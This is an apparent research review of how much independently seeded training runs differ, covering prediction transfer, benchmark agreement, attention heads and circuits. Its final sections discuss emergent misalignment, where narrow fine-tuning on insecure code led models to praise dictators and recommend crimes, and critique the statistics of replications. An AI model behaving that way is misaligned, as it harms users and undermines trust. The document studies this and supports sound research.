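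In the first test, the study held out each of the ten checkpoints in turn and predicted how quickly the two versions would diverge. Adding the score to the simple measurements reduced the error by 14.5% (95% interval −3.3% to 30.7%, p = 0.143), so the gain was uncertain even within one run. Most of the ten predictions were also interpolations, because the predictor was fitted to the checkpoints on either side.

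The second test used ten checkpoints from each of three runs with different seeds. It held out one whole run at a time and did all scaling and tuning on the other two. A positive number in the table means that adding the score reduced the error.

| Predicted quantity | Reduction in error | Interval from resampling whole runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the difference | −4.1% | −11.9% to −0.6% | 0.25 |
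| Final difference in weights | −3.4% | −7.1% to 3.5% | 0.75 |
| Final difference in updates | 4.0% | −0.8% to 7.8% | 0.50 |
| Share of predicted tokens that changed | 6.3% | −0.9% to 14.4% | 0.50 |

The score helped with two quantities and hurt with two, and the study concludes that it has no consistent advantage. The p-values are not very informative, because this test can't produce one below 0.25 with three runs. The 95% intervals are more informative, because their ends are the results in the worst and best single runs, assuming the usual percentile method. A bootstrap that draws three runs with repeats has a one in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of picking the worst run all three times, and the same chance of picking the best run all three times. Each chance is larger than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. By this reading, the score made predictions of early growth worse in all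 three runs.

The fall from 14.5% to −4.1% should not be attributed entirely to the split, because the second test also measured growth over a different stretch of training and compared the score with a larger set of simple measurements, including the current loss. That larger set leaves less for the score to add under any split. Isolating the effect of the split would require applying both splits to the same predictor and data.

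A coarser pattern did recur. The disturbance's effect was about 25, 46 and 11 times as large at the high-score checkpoint as at the low-score one in the three runs. The high-score checkpoint came at a different step each time (2,000, 1,500 and 3,500). But the high-score checkpoints also came earlier in training, when the learning rate was higher, so this contrast doesn't show that the score itself is responsible.

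### A signal that stays relative to its own run

Truong examined a similar question in a one-layer transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 after 96. Two checkpoints can have the same loss and still react differently to further training. Truong measured this by tripling the weight decay for 200 steps and comparing the test loss at step 500 with that of an undisturbed copy.

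The first experiment tested whether the reaction is a stable property of a checkpoint. From ten fresh seed blocks, it took 114 checkpoints and repeated the comparison three times for each with different batches. The measure of reproducibility is

$$\rho_{\text{state}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}} + \sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}}$$

where the first variance describes differences between checkpoints, after removing differences between runs, and the second describes differences between repetitions from the same checkpoint. The values 0.133 and 0.009 give 0.934, with a 95% interval from 0.894 to 0.967 over seed blocks. A reaction to the pulse is thus highly repeatable at this horizon, though by 2,000 steps the figure falls to 0.53.

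Truong then pooled the ten blocks with five earlier ones and tried to predict the reaction from 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. Truong first removed whatever weight size, training loss and test loss could explain, then subtracted each seed block's average from both the descriptors and the reaction. A regression fitted to all but one block, with each block left out in turn, explained up to 17.5% of the remaining variance in the omitted block. The five p-values ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005.

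So the relationship carried over to unseen seed blocks, but only in relative terms. It can indicate that a checkpoint will react more strongly than the average for its block, but not what that average is, because the analysis subtracted it.

A harder task was to match checkpoints across runs. A scoring rule paired each checkpoint with the one from another seed block that was predicted to react most similarly. Adding the descriptors to the rule reduced the difference in reaction between paired checkpoints by 16.1%.

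To test whether this gain came from real information, Truong constructed placebo descriptors. Each placebo kept the part of a descriptor that can be predicted from the weight size and the losses, and replaced the rest with the corresponding values from a checkpoint in another seed block. This preserves the descriptors' link to the conventional measurements but breaks any further link to the reaction. Across 100 placebos, the median gain was 12.9%, and 30% of them equalled or exceeded the real gain of 16.1%.

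Scrambled data improves the matching because the conventional measurements affect the reaction in complicated ways, and additional features correlated with them help the rule fit that relationship better. In a related comparison, artificial descriptors with the same link to the conventional measurements had a median placebo gain of 11.4%, while pure noise had 3.1%. A researcher who compared the descriptors only with the simpler rule would have credited them with a gain that mostly doesn't depend on their content.

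The negative result is informative only if the test could have detected a signal, so Truong also ran a positive control. It added a known signal about the reaction to the real descriptors, in increasing amounts, and repeated the whole analysis. The test reliably separated the descriptors from their placebos once the signal reached 0.71, on a scale where the real descriptors measured 0.09.

The control shows that the method can detect strong signals. It also implies that the method would probably miss a signal as weak as the real one even if it carried over perfectly, so failing to find transfer is not evidence against it. The matching task also required partners to have different weight decay, so they differed in recipe as well as seed.

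### Predictors that did transfer

Some predictors found during training work on other runs. One example is a forecast of when a model will acquire an induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the fact that a head that attends to the preceding token has to form first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different seeds, and recorded when each of these two heads appeared.

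The ability to copy repeated patterns emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the earlier component. Runs reached the two points in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but was crossed a median of only 50 steps before the ability emerged. Howe used 15 runs to set the width of a forecast interval at 300 steps, and the interval contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then kept the rule fixed and tested it on new runs with new settings. It succeeded in all 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

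With one forecast per run, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The forecast also relies on a known mechanism, since the second component uses the output of the first. This mechanism is a reason to expect the order to hold in other runs, and there is no such reason when two quantities are correlated only because both drift.

Other results are mixed. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) used some runs to choose rules that warn of sudden jumps in loss, then tested the rules on other runs. Several rules caught all 23 jumps there. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studied graph anomaly detectors, which are models that flag unusual networks of connected items. For each detector, it found the best checkpoint from one seed and used the same point in training for other seeds. More than half of the advantage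 carried over for six detectors, but for two, this choice was worse than taking the last checkpoint.

Zhao and colleagues showed forecasters the first 20% of a run and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best language model's error was 66% lower than the error from repeating the last observed value. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the reduction was 43%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, and Smolyanskiy and Shock could not reliably predict collapses either.

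### What holding out a run cannot test

In leave-one-run-out, the test run comes from the same collection as the training runs. If all of them share a model size and a dataset, the result doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other sizes or data. Howe's delay of 975 steps was accurate across 30 seeds, but halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the delay 2.3 times as long. Leave-one-run-out on the original 30 runs could not have revealed this. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, which succeeded in all 5 runs at another learning rate. The new interval is much wider, though. If the first component appears at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to 6,800.

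The meaning of a signal can also change with the data. Howe designed 10 runs on an artificial language where attending to the preceding token is useful in itself but the copying ability could never form. The first component appeared in all 10 runs, giving a false alarm each time.

In larger language models, a pattern can hold across runs from the same base model but transfer poorly to another base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied which maths problems a model gets better at through reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward for correct answers. The study covers 18 trained versions of two base models and groups versions of shared origin into families. Within each base model, the gains of one version usually predicted those of a version from another family better than the best statistic computed from the base model did. This was true in 8 of 8 cases for one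 base model and 9 of 10 for the other. But average gains on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two base models. A researcher who held out runs of a single base model would have found good transfer and missed this limit.

The method also can't correct for choices that a researcher made after looking at the same runs. Truong acknowledges this about the 17.5% result, because the fifteen blocks had already influenced which descriptors and controls the analysis used. Only the reproducibility figure of 0.934 came from runs that Truong trained after finalizing the analysis.

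Smolyanskiy and Shock show how much such choices can matter even when each run contributes only one value to the analysis. After withdrawing their first claim, they tried 108 other statistics as predictors of collapse in 17 runs. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, about what chance would produce for the best of 108. They then trained 12 new runs, in which that statistic's correlation was −0.17 with one measure of collapse and −0.09 with another.

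## How much do independent training runs differ?

Every way of measuring between-run variance, including holding out a run, requires several runs. If this variance were known to be tiny, one run would be enough to represent its training recipe. Several groups have trained the same model many times, and how much variation they found depends heavily on what they measured. Two runs usually end with nearly the same loss and similar average scores, but the resulting models' answers to individual questions often differ, and some skills appear in one run and not in another.

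### Loss and average scores

Loss varies least between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models of 300 million parameters with different starting weights and data orders, and their final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082. A difference of that size changes the probability a model gives to a typical next token by less than 1%. The standard deviation was 0.0076 for five models that differed only in starting weights, and 0.0072 for five that differed only in data order. A standard deviation from five runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the differences between these three figures are not statistically significant. Still, much of the variation remained when either the data order or the starting weights were fixed.

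The main public evidence on benchmark scores comes from PolyPythias, a set of extra Pythia training runs by van der Wal and colleagues. Together with the original runs, it provides ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same recipe but different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy curves for models of the same size were mostly close together, except for two runs at 410 million parameters.

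The runs also passed through the same phases at about the same time. Until about step 1,000, the models' answers were close to random. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, information such as parts of speech became readable from their internal activity. From then until step 100,000, the models gradually settled on their final answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also report that curves of this kind from different model sizes have average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as in Yule's examples, two curves with the same broad trend correlate strongly even if they differ in other ways.

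*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Their average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training first on artificial sequences of brackets raised those averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a study with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

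Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that the choice of seed can change benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu warns that the gains of about 2% reported for new architectures often come from chance. Averaging over many benchmarks hides some of this variation because a seed that does badly on one may do well on another.

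### The same score from different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' answers question by question. They used Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same option, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. κ between the run with seed 0 and the others peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

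If each question has four options and the answers are spread evenly among them, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option 62.5% of the time. They can still have identical scores. In this invented example, two runs answer 1,000 questions:

| | Run B right | Run B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run A right | 480 | 120 |
| Run A wrong | 120 | 280 |

Both runs score 60%. If they choose the same wrong option on 145 of the 280 questions that both get wrong, they agree on 625 questions and κ is 0.5. Only one run is right on 240 questions, and the difference between their scores depends only on how evenly those are split. If either run is equally likely to be the correct one on each of them, the difference has a standard deviation of about 15 questions, or 1.5 points. So runs that disagree on more than a third of the questions will usually score within about 3 points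 of each other.

One run may then be enough to estimate a recipe's average score, but not to claim that models trained this way will answer a particular question correctly. In the example, run B correctly answers only 80% of the questions that run A gets right.

The early peak in κ doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things by step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models started with the same wrong default answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the models' full predictions. They took five of the PolyPythias seeds at each of the five sizes and compared the probabilities that the runs gave to every possible next token, at 4,662 positions in text held back from training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

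$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two runs give to token $s$. It is zero when the two runs make identical predictions and grows as they differ.

Until about step 16, the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so the divergence was low and hardly changed. From step 16 to step 256, it fell sharply as all the runs learned how common each token is. Their predictions did not yet depend on context, so they differed little. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context in different ways, and the divergence rose sharply. After that, the runs slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

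The models' loss fell throughout, even while the runs' predictions were becoming less alike. Suppose the correct next word is "river". Two untrained models with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens both give every token a probability of 1 in 50,000, so their predictions are identical and their loss is high. Later, both give "river" a probability of 0.5, but one gives most of the rest to "lake" and the other to "road". Their loss is still equal and much lower than before, but their predictions now differ.

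Runs also agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, runs differed more at the end of training than at the start. A claim about how models handle an unusual name or technical term therefore needs more runs than a claim about ordinary text.

How similar two runs look also depends on the measure. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, with six seeds for each of three architectures, and compared the log probabilities they gave to words. From step 80 on, the correlation was at least 0.93, even between architectures. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that such correlations can hide differences. Two models that base their predictions only on how common each word is will have a correlation near 1, even if one is much more confident than the other. Using another measure, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the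 Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found large differences between runs. In the 70-million-parameter PolyPythias models, the average discrepancy between two runs' predictions was larger than the average effect of the systematic bias the runs share.

### Outliers and different routes through training

Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size, using the four benchmarks on which every size beat chance. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters qualified, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Someone who had trained just one of the ten runs at that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

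A two-standard-deviation rule finds isolated bad runs but can miss a group of them, because bad runs increase the standard deviation. If three of ten runs failed equally badly and the other seven scored the same, each failure would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

Another way to find unusual runs is to examine the whole course of training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* and trained 40 runs on each of several tasks. They summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates the probability of moving between states. The sequence of states shows how a run progressed through training.

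On two image-classification tasks, all 40 runs took the same route. In modular addition, where the networks grokked, runs took different routes, and some learned the general rule thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. This difference came from the training recipes, not the tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilising features, batch normalisation and residual connections, from one of the image classifiers, its runs also took different routes. Runs on the faster route reached the target accuracy after about 3,530 steps on average, compared with 7,260 on the slower one. When they added layer normalisation to the addition network and used smaller batches, its runs all took the same route and it learned about 30 times faster.

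An estimate of between-run variance may not hold after a seemingly minor change to the training recipe. Hu and colleagues recommend using many seeds to study training, because the rare runs that a small sample misses can be the most informative.

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to PolyPythias. Every run except the two outliers moved through the states in the same order, and the outliers departed from that order long before their scores fell. But this may not give developers much warning, because the time a run spent in each state reliably predicted its final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

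Even without the outliers, the 410-million-parameter runs were the least consistent in timing. They first changed state at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. The 160-million-parameter runs first changed state at step 2,000, with no measurable spread. A step number can't be negative, so a spread larger than the average suggests that a few of the 410-million-parameter runs changed state much later than the rest.

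### Skills that only some runs acquire

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes, using 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 200 for addition. They tested whether the models could handle longer sequences than they had seen in training. For counting, they trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on 40.

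The smallest models all failed on the longer additions. At many larger sizes, the runs clustered into failures and successes, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for a sudden change when models reached the minimum depth needed for any run to succeed.

These clusters can make gradual progress look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 5, and 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The true average rises from 39 to 56. A researcher who trains one run at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump from 5 to 90, a 16% chance of seeing a collapse from 90 to 5, and a 48% chance of seeing no change.

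Averaging a few runs doesn't help much. If half of all runs succeed and score about 90, and the rest score about 5, the true average is 47.5, a score that no run gets. The average of three runs will be about 5, 33, 62 or 90. A quarter of the time, all three succeed or all three fail, so the researcher sees almost no variation and may conclude that runs barely differ. Otherwise, their standard deviation is about 49 points and the usual 95% interval is ±122 points, on a 0 to 100 scale.

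It is more informative to report the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs separately. As models in the counting task became wider, average accuracy across all runs fell over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

The clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each sequence, which changes smoothly as a model improves, though in the counting task the cluster of failures was more spread out. This suggests that the clusters don't arise only from using a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sequence.

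They then looked for clusters in larger language models, which cost too much to train from scratch hundreds of times. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, gave the last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into two groups. One scored near 0% because those models didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the split mostly reflects whether a run had relearned the test format. All the 1.5-billion-parameter runs scored around 25% or higher.

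Larger models may still form clusters. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs also split when the mixture contained other proportions of MMLU questions, in experiments with 20 seeds each. The amount of training also differed between the two sizes, with two passes through the data for the smaller model and five for the larger one.

The 80 runs of each model share nearly all of their pretrained weights, so for a claim about what pretraining produces they are a sample of one, like continuations from a single checkpoint. Fresh pretraining runs might differ more than these do, because their early histories would differ too, or less, because ordinary training doesn't involve randomising the top of a finished model and then training it to recover.

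The split did not appear in the training losses, whose distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A developer who compared only the losses would have concluded that the runs were nearly interchangeable.

In a third experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues avoided the problem of shared pretraining by training small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, a model has to move the second "can" to the front. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, would produce "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, and only the final test distinguished them. With a mixture of training sentences that favoured the correct rule, it was the larger models that split here, with most six-layer models scoring 100% on that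 test and some scoring 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%.

### Attention heads and circuits

Researchers who study a model's internals often analyse one run and hope that others work the same way. Trott's 36 Pythia runs offer a test of this for attention heads that attend to the preceding token. This kind of attention appeared at around step 1,000 in every model size, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance in its strength.

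But the checkpoints were too far apart to reveal small differences in timing. Around the point where the heads appear, each checkpoint comes at about twice the step of the one before, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would seem to have formed at the same time. All the differences in timing among Howe's 30 small transformers could have fallen between two such checkpoints.

The position of the heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The layer that does this job in one run could therefore differ in the next, though some head would probably still start doing it near step 1,000. Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns, not their contribution to the model's predictions.

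Independent runs can also show the same pattern at different strengths. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training in which models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine 160-million-parameter PolyPythias variants tested, and in all nine, replacing the second occurrence of the name improved the model's preference for the right answer. But accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, so one run would have been enough to discover the dip but not to estimate its depth.

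In the largest study of variation in attention heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 architectures, with 50 seeds each for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and five seeds each for 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs, then averaged the similarity scores. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

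That 0.70 is a weaker match than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity on this scale. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises it further. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more stable than the heads, but they measured it on a different scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

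They also found that switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, clearly increased the similarity of heads across seeds in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two training recipes can thus produce about equally good models but different amounts of variation between runs.

Circuits are harder to compare because the methods for finding them are unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly searched for the circuit behind a behaviour in the same trained model, resampling the test prompts each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections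 each would share about 14. Some changes to the search method's settings left almost no overlap, with values as low as 0.07.

The weights never changed, so this isn't between-run variance, but it would look like it to a researcher who searched for a circuit once in each of two runs and found an overlap of 0.56. She should first search several times within each run, then check whether circuits from different runs overlap less than circuits from the same run. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. Trott's results are less exposed to this problem because the heads behaved almost identically whichever stories he used as test text.

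### Which quantities were stable, and in which models

| Quantity | Models | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| **More stable** | | |
| Final loss | 300M parameters, 5 seeds | Standard deviation 0.008 |
| Average score over many benchmarks | 3B, 3 seeds | 54.0 to 54.5 |
| When attention to the preceding token appears | 14M to 410M, 9 seeds each | Around step 1,000 at every size |
| **Less stable** | | |
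| Answers to individual questions | 14M to 410M, 10 seeds each | κ about 0.5 |
| Effect of bracket training on grammar scores | 3B, 3 seeds | −0.3 to +0.9 points |
| Layer of the heads that attend to the preceding token | 14M, 9 seeds | Layer 3 or 4 |
| Lowest accuracy during the repeated-name dip | 160M, 9 variants | 14.7% to 36.3% |
| Choice of grammatical rule | Six-layer models, 80 seeds | Most score 100%, some 0% |

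The quantities that are stable across runs are mostly averages over many predictions, or events that every run goes through. Quantities vary more when they depend on a single answer, a single component or which of two solutions a run reaches. Behaviours that matter for safety may belong to either group, and most of the evidence on them comes from fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether runs become more alike as models grow. In the study by Fehlauer and colleagues, larger models reconverged faster. But in PolyPythias, the 410-million-parameter runs had the least consistent timing, and in the grammar experiment, only the deeper models split.

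Public collections of repeated pretraining runs can't settle this because their models are small. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the cost of computing. They list one other such collection for GPT-2 models, with ten runs at 124 and 355 million parameters. The 18 models from Michaelov and colleagues have between 130 and 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models from different starting weights in 2024 and analysed 21 checkpoints, but the checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues described that work in 2025.

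## Safety behaviours observed during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on when harmful behaviour appears in training concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

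One run is enough to show that narrow fine-tuning can have this effect. Claims about the effect's strength, or the step at which it begins, have to hold for other seeds too.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) replicated the effect in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. The original rate was 20%, but the two studies may differ in more than the seed, so the gap does not measure between-run variance. The contrast between insecure code and the security-course material is less certain. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both datasets. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the course material, the reverse of the original order.

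### Sudden or gradual onset

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that models become misaligned over a narrow window of training steps. They used a minimal form of LoRA in which each added matrix is the product of just two vectors, so a researcher can follow the path of one vector $v$ through training. At each step $t$, she compares the direction back to where the vector was five steps earlier with the direction to where it will be five steps later:

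$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}$$

The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself, so a sharp turn appears as a peak. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes the transition as occurring across model families and sizes. That is better evidence for a general claim than several seeds of one model.

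Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They scored some checkpoints on 50 answers to each of eight questions. A peak appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and the later phases had no matching peak.

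Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, but their evidence on timing is limited. They don't report how many seeds they used, and all their runs start from one base model. The three phases occur in sequence within the same run, so they are not independent replications. A run without a clear transition shows that the transition doesn't always occur, but is little help in estimating how often it does.

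Rao and colleagues' more useful finding is that the length of the training answers affected their result. At first, training on about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign the model again. More seeds would not have exposed this problem, because every run would have used the same mismatched answers.

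Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual change. For most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would produce a less misaligned model. They recorded the largest difference in alignment between any two runs where the one with lower loss was also better aligned. This difference shrank as they added evaluation questions, as expected if it were mostly noise.

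Misalignment in the same run can rise gradually when plotted against loss but suddenly when plotted against training steps, if the loss falls steeply over a few dozen steps. Averaging over seeds can also hide a sudden change. If half the runs become misaligned at step 12 and the other half at step 24, the average curve between those steps shows half the full effect, even though no individual run is at that level.

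### Twelve models, two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein's study is a good test of whether such findings hold when the seed changes. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters for about 40 steps, once on insecure code and once on secure code for each seed. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another model scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code, which controls for the damage that any fine-tuning might do.

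The two seeds are probably separate fine-tuning runs, because the researchers report separate training histories for them, and some of these differ greatly. Their description of the method could also mean that they evaluated each model twice with different seeds.

The study classifies misalignment as consistent if the difference was significant on both seeds and inconsistent if it was significant on only one.

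| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
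| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

Schreiber and Goldstein write that six models never showed the effect, but their summary table lists seven. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed.

The p-values come from tests on individual completions, so they show whether two particular fine-tuned models differ. Any two models would differ somewhat, like Hurlbert's two ponds. The p-values also don't show whether the effect differs between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B has a p-value of 0.051 on one seed and below 0.001 on the other, but the two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. This calculation derives the standard error from the first p-value and assumes the second seed's is similar. The seeds of the other two "inconsistent" models are about 0.7 and 1.8 standard errors apart, so all three models could have the same true effect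 on both seeds.

The clearest sign of a real difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as showing no effect. Training on insecure code made the model slightly worse on one seed and slightly better on the other. The two results are about 2.8 standard errors apart, though one such gap among eleven models could still be due to chance.

The spread between seeds can also be used to estimate the error. Across the 11 models with two results, the difference score has a pooled standard deviation between seeds of about 0.53, so the average of two seeds has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.83. Four models have averages outside this margin: DeepSeek-V3.1 at 3.74, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base at 1.82, Llama-3.1-70B at 1.53 and Qwen3-235B at 1.12. By this analysis, two of the "inconsistent" models have an average effect too large to be explained by variation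 between seeds.

GPT-OSS-20B also exceeds the margin, but in the opposite direction, at −0.97. The margin of 0.83 is too narrow for this model, because its p-values imply a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of completions alone. This shows the weakness of pooling, which assumes that all models vary equally between seeds.

### Counting by model

The main practical recommendation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is to stop training early. For each misaligned run, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions didn't differ significantly, then measured how much of the intended skill, writing insecure code, the model had learned by that point. They counted misalignment as avoidable if the model had learned at least 90% of it, which was true in 5 of 7 cases.

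The seven cases come from five models. The table shows the last safe step of each misaligned run, with the share of the skill learned by then in brackets. A dash means the model was not significantly misaligned on that seed.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93.3%) | Step 8 (100%) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | – | Step 36 (98.5%) | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | – | Step 32 (100%) | Yes |
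| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (96.6%) | Step 12 (75.1%) | On one seed only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | Step 28 (87.2%) | No |

Misalignment was avoidable in three of the five models, unavoidable in Llama-3.1-70B, and avoidable on only one seed in Qwen3-235B. Even those three may not be independent cases, because DeepSeek-V3.1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Counting the five models instead of the seven runs barely changes the average skill retained (from 93.0% to 93.6%), but it weakens the evidence, because results from five models are compatible with almost any true rate.

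A similar problem affects a correlation in the paper. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning lost more alignment during it, with r = −0.60 and p = 0.002. The p-value for a correlation depends on the number of observations $n$ through

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With 23 observations, $t$ is −3.44 and the p-value is about 0.002. With 13, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.03. Twelve models with two seeds each, minus the one missing result, make 23 observations, so the test almost certainly treats both seeds of a model as independent. Schreiber and Goldstein report another correlation for starting alignment, −0.15 with p = 0.50, which also fits 23 observations.

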